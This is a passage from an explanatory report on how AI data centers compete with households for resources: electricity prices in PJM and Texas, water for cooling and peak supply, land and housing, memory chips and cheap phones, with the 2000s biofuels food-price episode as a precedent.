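The clearest case of data centers raising prices comes from PJM, the grid operator for Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and several other states. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and also for promising to be available when demand peaks. It sets the second payment in capacity auctions, in which it forecasts the peak, adds a safety margin and accepts offers from plants, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough capacity. Every plant it accepts receives the same price.

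In PJM's auction for the year starting June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, and the total cost from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the auction without data centers' existing and forecast demand. It attributed $9.3 billion of the total, or 63%, to data centers.

If PJM's customers split that $9.3 billion equally across the roughly 800 billion kilowatt-hours they use in a year, each would pay 1.2 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $12 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. This is a rough estimate. Some utilities own power plants that receive the higher payments, which can offset part of the cost to their customers. But homes may bear more than an equal share because they use a lot of power at peak times.

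The monitor also blamed the auction's rules. PJM had left out some old plants that it was paying separately to stay open, and some owners did not have to offer their capacity. Changing either rule would also have lowered the total substantially. Each calculation changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, so the results overlap and can't be added together. When supply is this tight, removing almost any cause of the shortage lowers the price sharply. The previous year's price had also been unusually low, which makes the increase look larger.

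Part of the demand in the auction was only a forecast. The research firm Rhodium Group concludes that proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM, so customers can pay for data centers that nobody builds. According to *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, by the environmental group NRDC, higher energy prices in PJM have probably affected bills more than higher capacity prices, which the auctions set.

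These costs began to reach bills in June 2025. The studies by Meeks and colleagues and Watten and colleagues don't include them because both use data that end in 2024.

### What a higher price does to a household

Electricity is a necessity, so people cut back very little when its price rises. Watten and colleagues cite research showing that a 10% increase reduces use by only about 1% in the short run. At that rate, a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and faces a 2.1% price increase will use about 20 kilowatt-hours less, roughly what it would save by running the air conditioning less for a day and skipping a few loads of laundry. It will also pay about $35 more a year. So far, data centers have taken very little electricity away from the average American home, and have mostly left it with less money to spend on other things.

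The same sum matters more to a poor household. A monthly bill of $183 is 12% of a $1,500 monthly income and about 2% of an $8,000 one. An extra $12, the rough figure for PJM, is 0.8% of the smaller income and 0.15% of the larger. Families who could barely pay before may fall behind, and a utility can cut off customers who don't pay. Losing service this way would be the harshest form of price rationing, and it wouldn't show up in an average price.

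The price studies don't measure unpaid bills or shutoffs. Consumer Reports' *Inside the Energy Affordability Crisis* describes people whose electric bills have become unsustainable, but their hardship comes from the whole bill, and most of the recent increase seems to have causes other than data centers. To estimate how much data centers contribute to this hardship, researchers would have to compare unpaid bills and shutoffs before and after data centers arrive, at utilities with and without them, and separately for poor customers. In an early summer 2026 Heatmap Pro poll cited by NCEA, 53% of respondents already blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, up from 28% a year earlier.

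### Why faster growth could be different

The historical estimates come from a period when most grids had capacity to spare. Watten and colleagues counted 21.3 gigawatts of data centers added in the lower 48 states over the ten years to 2024. Developers have announced projects that would bring Texas alone to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, including about 8 gigawatts already running.

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) tracked American counties from 2010 to 2024 and found that power plant capacity responded about three years after a county got its first data centers. A region that gets one data center can manage that delay without much trouble, but a region that gets a new one every few months may be short of power the whole time, with expensive plants setting the price of electricity.

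New equipment may also cost more than old equipment, which would reverse the result of the fixed-cost example. Watten and colleagues warn that gas turbines are on back order, transformers are scarce and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and they accept that such constraints could reverse their own result. An AI slump could also reverse it. Suppose the utility in the example spends $40 million to serve a data center that then buys only 0.05 billion kilowatt-hours instead of 0.25 billion. The charge rises to 13.3 cents instead of 11.2, and other customers pay most of the cost.

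US electricity prices may have started to outpace inflation. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* reports that they roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose faster in 2025. The review, published by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy with support from Google's charitable arm, attributes the 2025 increase to a range of regional causes rather than to growing demand alone. Berkeley Lab puts that year's increase at 2.5% above inflation, according to E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*.

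Researchers have to use models to estimate effects over the next few years. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices than through grid reinforcement*, simulated the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data-center projects in place. With no new power plants or power lines, the shortfall from May to October would equal 9.5% to 13.4% of the electricity supplied. This shortage would be in addition to any price increase.

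If companies build new plants and power lines together, supply meets all the demand in the model. Residential costs still rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in those months, or $16.40 for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new lines. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather. Letting companies build gas plants next to the data centers reduces it to 0.92 cents, because less power has to travel over crowded lines.

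Many announced projects will never open, but the price increase would not shrink in proportion. Zhou and colleagues find that the wholesale part of the increase is 1.12 cents if all the announced capacity is built and 0.67 cents if only a quarter is. They also assume that planners know what is coming and build the cheapest combination of plants and lines in time. Real utilities face permits, lawsuits and late deliveries, so costs could be higher. The model does not include technology companies' pledges to protect other customers from some of these costs.

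A national average would hide much of the regional effect of data centers on electricity prices. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) models what would happen if nobody built new generation for the planned data centers. Losses to the rest of the American economy stay below 0.1% of national output, but wholesale electricity prices rise by 20% to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas. In *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026), Kay, Kilian and Taylor expect data centers to add only 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to national inflation in 2030. The cost of living could rise much more than that for someone on a low income in Dallas or Richmond.

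## How much water data centers use, and whose

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, and evaporating water is often the cheapest way to get rid of it. American data centers get 97% of that water from the municipal systems that also supply homes, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). Utilities normally sell water at a set rate, so when supply is short, they are more likely to refuse a connection or charge for new pipes than to raise the price suddenly.

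### Cooling, power plants and chips

*Estimating data center water use* (Eric Masanet, 2026) describes three loops that remove heat from a data center. In the first, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. The second, which often uses chilled water, carries it out of the computer hall. The third releases it outdoors, and most of the water loss happens there. In an open cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of air and some of it evaporates. Minerals build up in the rest, so operators regularly drain part of it and top up the tower. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour.

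"Closed-loop" cooling does not necessarily avoid this loss. Filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data center takes only as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But a data center with closed loops inside may still evaporate water in a cooling tower outside, or spray it on outdoor coolers in hot weather.

Power plants use water too, because many of them boil it to drive turbines and evaporate more to cool the steam. American data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to EPRI (a gallon is 3.8 liters). Generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons, according to the Water Foundation. Both figures come from the December 2024 Berkeley Lab report by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues. Dividing them by the report's estimate of the electricity data centers used that year, 176 terawatt-hours, gives about 0.4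 liters per kilowatt-hour at the data center and 4.5 liters at the power plant.

The second number depends heavily on how analysts count the water that evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs. Attributing all of it to electricity gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour of American hydropower. The figure falls to 4.3 liters if analysts subtract what the land would have lost without the dam and divide the rest equally among the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control.

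Chip factories also use water, but companies publish little about it and most studies leave it out, which could be a large omission. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 99% of one large technology company's water footprint comes from its supply chain.

### Saving water costs electricity

A dry cooler works like a car radiator, blowing outside air over pipes of hot liquid. It needs almost no water, but the site usually uses more electricity for fans and chillers. Han and colleagues compare two Nevada data centers owned by one company. The one that relied mainly on dry cooling used 6.4% to 10.2% more electricity per unit of computing, averaged over the year, and the gap widens in hot weather. Another company expects evaporative cooling to cut electricity demand at its Louisiana sites by 25% to 35% when the grid is busiest.

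Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of computers, draws 110 megawatts in all and evaporates 1.1 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. Switching to dry cooling would save about 250 million gallons a year at the site. With the Nevada penalty, the site would draw another 7 to 11 megawatts. Generating that electricity would consume roughly 70 to 120 million gallons a year, at 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. The switch would still save water overall, and it would move the remaining use from the town's drinking supply to wherever the power plants are.

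AI equipment that runs hotter may weaken the trade-off. If the coolant can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C. Even so, one new data center in Indiana with closed-loop liquid cooling has secured 8 million gallons of water a day for the hottest weather.

### A 24-fold range for the same country

Analysts usually estimate the total with one formula:

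water = computing electricity × (on-site water per kWh + overhead × power-plant water per kWh)

As in the electricity estimates, the overhead accounts for cooling and wiring losses. Masanet reviewed 31 studies and combined published low and high assumptions to see how far apart two US forecasts for 2030 could be.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity (terawatt-hours) | 295 | 612 |
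| On-site water (liters per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Overhead | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Power-plant water (liters per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| Total water consumed (billion gallons) | 107 | 2,550 |

Differences in electricity demand account for only a factor of two. Most of the gap comes from the values used for water per kilowatt-hour. Some of the high values are badly out of date, such as one 2025 study's power-plant figure, which is based on data from 1995 to 2000. The low power-plant value leaves out hydropower.

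Han and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by using the 2024 sustainability reports of 12 data center companies. On-site water consumption ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, so the choice of company matters as much as the choice of model. If those rates don't change, American data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons on site in 2030. If the rates fall by 10% a year, the total will be roughly half that.

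Company reports on water use leave large gaps. Latitude Media found that Meta was the only one of the largest operators to publish how much water was used to generate the electricity it bought. In 2024, that was more than 20 times what its data centers consumed directly. Amazon tracks its own figure but has not released it. Totals for individual sites can be even harder to get. Undark (2025) reports that a city in Oregon lost a months-long fight with a newspaper to keep a Google data center's water use secret.

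### How much water one question takes

Google's figure is 0.26 milliliters, about five drops, for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the electricity behind the prompts, including idle machines kept ready for busy periods. They subtracted the building's overhead and multiplied by the 1.15 liters that Google's sites consume per kilowatt-hour of computing:

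(0.24 − 0.02) watt-hours × 1.15 milliliters per watt-hour ≈ 0.25 milliliters.

The small difference from 0.26 comes from rounding. The calculation leaves out power plants, chip factories and the training of the model. Adding only the power plants can change the answer many times over:

| What the figure includes | Milliliters per prompt |
|---|---|
| Water evaporated on site (Google's figure) | 0.26 |
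| All water withdrawn on site, of which Google consumes 80% | 0.33 |
| Evaporated on site, plus power plants at 1.11 liters per kWh | 0.53 |
| Evaporated on site, plus power plants at 4.5 liters per kWh | 1.3 |
| Evaporated on site, plus hydropower charged with all reservoir evaporation | 20 |

The last figure is nearly 80 times the first, for the same prompt on the same chips.

Elsworth and colleagues call their result orders of magnitude lower than earlier estimates, such as 45 milliliters from the French company Mistral and 10 to 50 from Ren's group. Those estimates are for other models, and Mistral's comes from a life-cycle assessment, which covers more than cooling. Google's own figure would have been close to 9 milliliters a year earlier, because its energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025 while its water use per kilowatt-hour stayed the same.

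A median text prompt is also not representative of heavier uses. An AI agent's task that used 1,000 times as much energy would evaporate about a quarter of a liter of water on site, or 1.3 liters including the water evaporated at average power plants to supply its electricity.

### Irrigation, golf courses and households

American farms withdraw about 105 billion gallons of water a day for irrigation, based on national shares cited by Han and colleagues, and public water systems withdraw 35.4 billion. Data centers withdrew 68 to 79 million gallons a day for cooling in 2024, so irrigation takes more than 1,300 times as much.

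The popular comparison with golf depends on whether the water used by power plants is counted. Golf courses use 2,080 million gallons a day, according to The Next Web's *Kevin O’Leary says data centres use less water than golf courses*. That is about 44 times what data centers consumed on site in 2023, but only about three times their total when the power plants that supply them are included. Only around 10% of the water golf courses use is drinking water, whereas data centers mostly use drinking water.

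Comparisons with homes can understate how much water data centers consume. EPRI equates the 17.4 billion gallons that data centers consumed with the household use of 580,000 Americans. But city homes return most of their water through the sewer and consume only 5% to 15% of it. Data centers evaporate about three quarters of the water they take in. If homes consume 10%, the data centers consumed as much water as the households of 5.8 million people.

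### The case against worrying

Andy Masley argues in *The AI water issue is fake* that big numbers without context have alarmed the public. Masley heads an effective altruism organization in Washington and says he is not an expert, but he has caught serious mistakes. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* reported that a planned Google data center near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Masley pointed out that this figure was about a thousand times too high because of a mix-up in units, and Hao acknowledged the error.

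He calculates that data centers consumed 0.04% of America's freshwater on site in 2023, or 0.2% including the water used to generate their electricity. The 0.2% looks too low. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours, and multiplying that by his figure of 4.35 liters per kilowatt-hour gives closer to 0.5%, which is still small.

Masley's better argument is about what a dry region gets for its water. Arizona's data centers were expected to use 905 million gallons in 2025, compared with 29 billion for golf courses in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. He estimates that data centers there bring in 50 times as much tax per gallon as golf. He adds that where water is plentiful, large customers can lower a utility's average costs, much as they can spread the cost of power lines. A town may end up with more water and more money if a data center replaces a business that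 uses more water, but the data center adds to total demand if that business stays open.

Jonathan Koomey, who worked on the Berkeley Lab report, told Undark that data centers' water footprints should leave out the water used by power plants because people rarely count it for other industries. Fengqi You of Cornell University, who has also studied computing's footprint, doesn't expect a nationwide water crisis in the near term. Both said the severity of the problem depends on the place, and You expects big problems where water is already scarce. Since 2022, two thirds of new American data center construction has been in areas of high water stress, according to the Water Foundation.

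### The hottest day of the year

A town cannot borrow water from a rainy state as easily as a utility can import power. Its pumps, pipes and treatment plant also have to meet demand on the busiest day, which for data centers is usually one of the hottest. Engineers describe this with a peaking factor:

peak-day demand = peaking factor × average daily demand.

For most groups of customers, peak water use is 1.5 to 2.5 times average use. Han and colleagues find that it is about 3 to 10 times the average for data centers, and higher at sites that use water only in hot weather. One planned AI data center in Wisconsin would average 23,000 gallons a day, about as much as 170 homes use indoors. It has asked for a peak supply of 700,000 gallons a day, the average indoor use of about 5,000 homes. In the latest national survey, from 2006, the average water system serving 3,301 to 10,000 people had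 680,000 gallons a day to spare.

A data center with a more water-efficient design can use little water over a year and still take up a small town's whole reserve at peak demand. In West Des Moines, Iowa, one data center used 4.3 times as much water in its busiest month as in an average month. It was the utility's largest customer in both 2024 and 2025, despite using relatively little in the cooler months. The utility had announced in 2022 that it would consider new data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak water use.

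Han and colleagues estimate that American data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if their water intensity doesn't change. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. The estimate assumes a peaking factor of 4.5 and includes reserves that operators may never use, and the peaks would not all fall on the same day. If water intensity falls by 10% a year, data centers will need 227 to 604 million gallons a day.

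Time is a bigger obstacle for the industry than money, since finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years. The new capacity would cost $7 billion to $58 billion in the first case, and some developers already pay for upgrades, including one that has pledged up to $400 million in Louisiana. A town with no spare capacity can insist on dry cooling, but then the data center draws more electricity on the hot afternoons when the grid is also short of power.

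### Who gave up water, and who refused

Newton County, Georgia, became the best-known American case after residents near a Meta data center reported that their taps had run dry. Masley attributes this to sediment that construction stirred up in the groundwater, not to depletion. The data center was not yet operating and doesn't draw on local wells. It now uses about 2% of the county's water.

Demand did contribute to the county's later water problems. In 2025 another developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day, which the existing system could not supply and which could have used up the county's surplus. Upgrades for industrial customers and other growth could raise water rates by 33% over two years, compared with the usual 2% a year. Masley accepts that Meta contributed to the cost, along with a drug factory, a planned car plant and inflation.

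Even by Hao's corrected figure, the Google project near Santiago requested more water than the residents' entire consumption, Undark notes, and Chile was close to its 15th straight year of drought. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the project's approval and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the aquifer beneath the city. Marciniak recounts that Google withdrew the design and announced that a new one would use air cooling. The ruling spared the aquifer this project's demand, but more than a dozen other data centers exist or are planned in the region.

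A dispute in King George County, Virginia, concerns a much smaller amount. Amazon has applied to the state for up to 6.4 million gallons of groundwater a year, about what 130 homes use indoors. *Water wars erupt over data center proposal* (Scott, 2026) reports that ten days after the public notice of Amazon's application, the state told the county it was rejecting the county's own groundwater request. Because the state decides who may pump, the county's water utility has reason to worry that the state will give Amazon priority, even if Amazon takes very little.

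A developer has proposed a 330-megawatt data center in California's Imperial Valley that would use 287 million gallons (880 acre-feet) of Colorado River water a year, according to TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026). To keep total water use about the same, the developer has leased 160 acres of farmland and plans to stop irrigating it. Supporters of a Kansas project also compare its water use with that of irrigated crops, according to Moore's *An AI data center project for western Kansas might use less water* (2026).

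The Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility, holds the Imperial Valley's water rights in trust, so farmers there don't own their water outright. The district rejected the application, and the developer sued. Opponents fear the project would set a precedent for landowners to redirect water to whoever pays most. Landowners would then collect the money, while farmworkers, mechanics and truckers would lose work as fields went dry. The project itself would take only 0.03% of the district's annual entitlement, so nobody expects it to empty the river or threaten the food supply.

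## Land and manufactured equipment

The Imperial Valley project would take 160 acres out of farming just to free up water. Data centers also need land for their buildings, power lines and power plants, though the total is small compared with a country's farmland. They compete much harder for a few well-connected sites, and for equipment such as memory chips that factories cannot quickly make more of.

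### How much land data centers use

The largest data centers are now campuses of many buildings. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) compiles the land areas of recent American projects and of the power lines and power plants that serve them.

| Project | Acres | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon campus, Indiana | 1,200 | farmland |
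| Meta and Google sites, Nebraska | 900 each | farmland |
| Microsoft campus, Wisconsin | more than 1,270, up from 315 | not specified |
| Power lines and substations, Ozaukee County, Wisconsin | 1,120 to 3,800 | mostly farmland |
| Gas plant of up to 4.5 gigawatts, Homer City, Pennsylvania | 3,200 | former coal plant |
| Radian solar farm (300 megawatts), Texas | 2,300 | not specified |
| Mosey solar farm (500 megawatts), Nevada | 3,500 | public desert |

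*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists 675 data centers of the largest kind in the United States. If each occupied 1,200 acres, far more than most do, they would cover 810,000 acres. That is about four times the area of New York City, but less than 0.1% of America's roughly 880 million acres of farmland.

Solar power can take more land than the data center it supplies. The two solar farms in the table use 7 to 8 acres per megawatt of capacity, and solar panels produce about a quarter of their capacity on average. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts would need about 3,000 acres of panels, plus batteries or other power plants for the night. Supplying all American data centers this way in 2030, at Berkeley Lab's central forecast of 649 terawatt-hours, would take about 2.2 million acres. That equals 0.25% of the country's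 farmland, or about 3% of the land under its cities and towns. Wind farms spread over a larger area, but the turbines and their access roads occupy little of it, and farmers can cultivate the rest.

Farmers can usually plant under power lines too, but they can't put up buildings there. Owners along a route have less choice than other sellers. Under American eminent domain law, a company with the necessary approval can ask a court for the right to use a strip of land, and the court sets the price if the owner won't agree to one. In Maryland, the energy company PSEG plans a 67-mile line called the Piedmont Reliability Project, partly because of growing data center demand in the region. Many landowners refused to let its surveyors in. The company sued them in 2025, and a federal judge ordered them to allow access even though the state had not yet decided whether to approve the line.

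### Why a few sites are so expensive

Only some land is suitable for a data center. Prince William County (2021), in northern Virginia, studied its own market and found that developers care most about fast fiber-optic connections, but also look for electricity, water, skilled workers and tax incentives. Neighboring Loudoun County had dense fiber networks by the 1990s and now has the world's largest cluster of data centers. *Beyond Loudoun* (Janney, 2026) counts 200 in operation there and 117 more on the way.

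Land suitable for a data center can sell for many times the ordinary price. The median price of land in Loudoun County was about $125,000 an acre in 2025, according to Landscape Architect's *AI data center developers outbidding home builders*, while one data center investor paid $6.3 million an acre for 97 acres. The comparison exaggerates data centers' effect because the median includes land without good connections or permission to build. But even a much smaller gap would price out most home builders.

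Suppose a developer plans to put $40 million of buildings and computers, roughly the cost of one megawatt of AI computing, on each acre. Paying $3.7 million for the acre instead of $125,000 raises the cost of the project by about 9%. A builder who puts four houses on the same acre would pay $925,000 per house for land, up from about $31,000. A developer may also prefer an expensive site that can get power soon to a cheap one that would wait years for it.

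In Prince William County, Virginia, a data center developer paid $31 million for a tract with rights for 250 homes, or $124,000 per permitted home. GlobeSt's *Data centers muscle in on developers turf* (2026) describes how sales like this led the chief executive of Stanley Martin, a home builder in northern Virginia, to wonder whether some of the land should be housing at all. In October 2025, Stanley Martin sold about 190 acres in the same county to Amazon for $700 million, or about $3.7 million an acre, according to The Real Deal's *Amazon drops historic sum on Virginia data center site* (2025).

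Data center developers sometimes buy existing homes. Near Chicago, a company paid nearly $1 million per house for a subdivision of 55 homes and demolished it to make room for three data centers, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America’s Land—and Home Builders Can’t Compete*. In Loudoun County, another developer offered $4.4 million an acre for a neighborhood of about 150 homes, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*. If the sale covered all 130 acres, the price would average $3.8 million per home.

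The owners in these cases may make a lot of money, but people who would have rented or bought the homes lose out, and they are hard to identify. Northern Virginia is short of more than 75,000 homes, according to the state's association of real estate agents. At four homes an acre, Amazon's 190 acres could have held 760 homes, or about 1% of the shortage. Zoning rules that limit the number of homes per acre probably contribute more to the shortage.

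George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports that homes closer to data centers sold for more in northern Virginia in 2023. Data centers there cluster near airports and highways, which could themselves raise house prices, so the finding doesn't establish how data centers affect them.

Demand for farmland also affects owners differently from everyone else. Farmers have turned down data center offers of as much as $120,000 an acre, according to GlobeSt's *Some farmers are rejecting massive data center buyouts* (2026), while the average acre of American farmland is worth a little over $4,000. Invested at 4%, $120,000 would bring in $4,800 a year, far more than an acre of corn does. Owners can weigh that money against their attachment to the land, but farmers rent about 40% of American farmland and have no such choice if the landlord sells.

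Public opposition can stop even a well-funded project. Developers planned a data center corridor of about 2,100 acres in Prince William County, Virginia. Bloomberg's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) describes the two main campuses as together roughly twice the size of New York's Central Park. Courts voided the zoning approvals after a dispute over newspaper notices. One developer abandoned its campus of more than 800 acres, and another kept fighting in court.

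The supply of land is fixed, but companies can create more well-connected sites by laying fiber and building substations elsewhere. Janney finds developers already moving to counties farther south as land near Loudoun runs short and the rules there tighten. Over several years, this should reduce the premium for existing data center sites. It will help families less if they need to live near jobs in Loudoun, because new cable in another county doesn't shorten their commutes.

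### The memory chip shortage

Memory chips are the clearest case so far of AI taking goods that ordinary buyers wanted. Phones, computers and AI servers all use DRAM, which holds data while a device is working on it, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of DRAM. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

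Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same silicon wafers. A wafer used for HBM can't be used for memory in phones, computers and cars, as CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* points out, and a gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. All three companies shifted production towards HBM because it was more profitable. In December 2025 Micron (2025) announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, citing data center demand.

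The contract price of a common DRAM chip then rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips, so its memory would cost $384 instead of about $70.

The increase affects cheap phones most. Memory used to make up 15% to 20% of the cost of a phone's parts. If the price of memory quadruples, $100 worth of parts costs $45 to $60 more. The maker of an $800 phone can absorb some of that or pass it on to customers who can pay in installments, but the maker of a $120 phone earns too little on each phone to absorb it.

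The market research firm IDC found that shipments of phones costing less than $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast that sales in emerging markets would fall by more than 20% over the year. Worldwide shipments were down 22% in the third quarter, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reported that another firm, Counterpoint, put the fall at 20%.

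*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes IDC's December 2026 forecast. IDC names AI data centers as the main cause of the decline.

| | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | 1,267 million | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million |
| Smartphones at $200 or more | 734 million | 773 million |

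The last row is the first row minus the second. The whole decline is in phones under $200, and sales of more expensive ones grow slightly. Some of that growth comes only from price increases, since a phone that cost $180 in 2025 may cost $220 in 2027. A buyer with $150 to spend has far less to choose from, and may keep her old phone, buy a used one or go without.

IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that these averages overstate the price rise for any particular phone, because the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if the remaining models' prices stay the same. IDC also expects computer shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, and computer prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027.

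Manufacturers allocate memory by advance contract as well as by price. By the end of September 2026, customers had reserved more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, with some contracts running until 2031, and had committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits, according to Bao's (鲍) *美光电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. Few makers of cheap phones could match that. Even with a contract, a smaller buyer may not get all the memory it needs. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, said its suppliers could not deliver all it had ordered, so it bought the rest on the open market for 30% to 50% more.

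### When more chips will arrive

Memory makers have a strong incentive to build more factories. Micron's revenue in its latest quarter was $54.2 billion, almost five times as much as a year earlier, and its gross margin was 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Only $13 of every $100 in sales went on making the chips. Much of the rest is scarcity rent, the extra profit that comes from a shortage. Unlike rent on land, this profit pays for new supply, which should eventually end the shortage.

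A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. SK Hynix's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. IDC and Team Group expect no relief before the second half of 2028, and SK Hynix has said the shortage will last until 2030. Sellers benefit when customers expect chips to stay scarce, so their forecasts deserve some caution, though Micron is backing its own forecast with about $25 billion of investment in six months.

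Past memory booms have ended once new factories opened, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes a risk of overcapacity later. This shortage is temporary in the sense that no physical limit stops companies from making more chips, but it could last a long time for phone buyers because IDC expects new capacity to go to AI servers first. If AI demand keeps growing as fast as companies can build factories, each new factory's output may be sold before it opens.

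The most advanced processor chips are less scarce. They also go into phones and computers, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that the four main designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's capacity to make these processors in 2024 and 2025. AI demand could grow for some time before it displaced many other buyers.

Data centers also compete with utilities for transformers and gas turbines, which Watten and colleagues found were scarce or on back order. Utilities need transformers for other purposes, such as replacing old ones and connecting new homes, so it is harder to tell how much of the wait is due to data centers than it is with memory chips.

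### When cars competed with people for grain

Going without food is much more serious than going without a new phone. The closest precedent for machines competing with people for food is the growth of biofuels in the 2000s, when American and European governments required or subsidized fuel made from crops. Filling a 15-gallon tank with pure ethanol takes about 136 kilograms of corn, which has enough calories to feed an adult for about seven months. Making the ethanol leaves roughly a third of the corn's weight as animal feed.

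The ecologist Salvador Pueyo mentions this episode in an argument about AI and economic growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that if AI made the economy astronomically large, even a tiny share of it would make a person rich. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), Pueyo replies that a tiny share might not buy enough to live on if food stayed scarce and other uses of land and energy pushed up its price. He points to the role of biofuels in recent famines but does not estimate its size.

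Food prices rose steeply in 2007 and the first half of 2008, and estimates of how much biofuels contributed range from about 3% to as much as 75%. The highest estimate comes from Donald Mitchell, a World Bank economist, who calculated that energy costs and a weaker dollar explained 25% to 30% of the rise in traded food prices between January 2002 and June 2008. He attributed most of the remaining 70% to 75% to biofuels and their consequences, including low grain stocks, speculation and export bans. Mark Rosegrant, of the International Food Policy Research Institute, used a model of world farming to estimate what grain prices would have been if biofuel production had kept growing at its slower 1990s pace. He found that the faster growth accounted for 30% of the rise in grain prices from 2000 to 2007. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that biofuels accounted for about 3%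 of the rise in world food prices over the year to spring 2008.

These economists were measuring different things. The White House figure covers only ethanol made from corn, and corn is a small part of the food index it used. It leaves out the price increases that spread to other foods when farmers switched from soybeans to corn and buyers switched from corn to wheat. Mitchell's figure includes too much, because it counts the effect of export bans, which governments imposed in response to high prices from every cause, not just biofuels. Rosegrant's 30% is the best guide to the direct effect on grain, but the period he studied ends before the worst months of 2008.

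Food prices fell sharply in the second half of 2008, as a recession began and harvests improved, even though ethanol production kept growing. Biofuels alone therefore can't explain the spike. Their production probably did the most damage by growing quickly when grain stocks were low, before farmers had time to plant more.

Farmers can raise yields and plant more of a crop that sells well, but the total area of good farmland hardly grows, so the competition for land continued after the price spike ended. American farmers still use roughly 30 million acres to grow corn for ethanol. Enough solar panels to supply every American data center in 2030 would take up less than a tenth as much farmland, even if all of them stood on farmland.

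## Emissions and air pollution

A developer has to buy a well-connected site from its owner, but the gas plant that powers the site can usually release its exhaust for free because nobody owns the air. Clean air is still rival, like land, because the atmosphere can take only so much waste before people are worse off.

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries, so a tonne from Virginia warms the planet as much as a tonne from Shanghai. (A tonne is 1,000 kilograms, about 10% more than an American ton.) Climate scientists use the term "carbon budget" for the amount people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Burning fuel also releases nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which stay in the air for days and harm people downwind, mostly nearby but sometimes hundreds of miles away.

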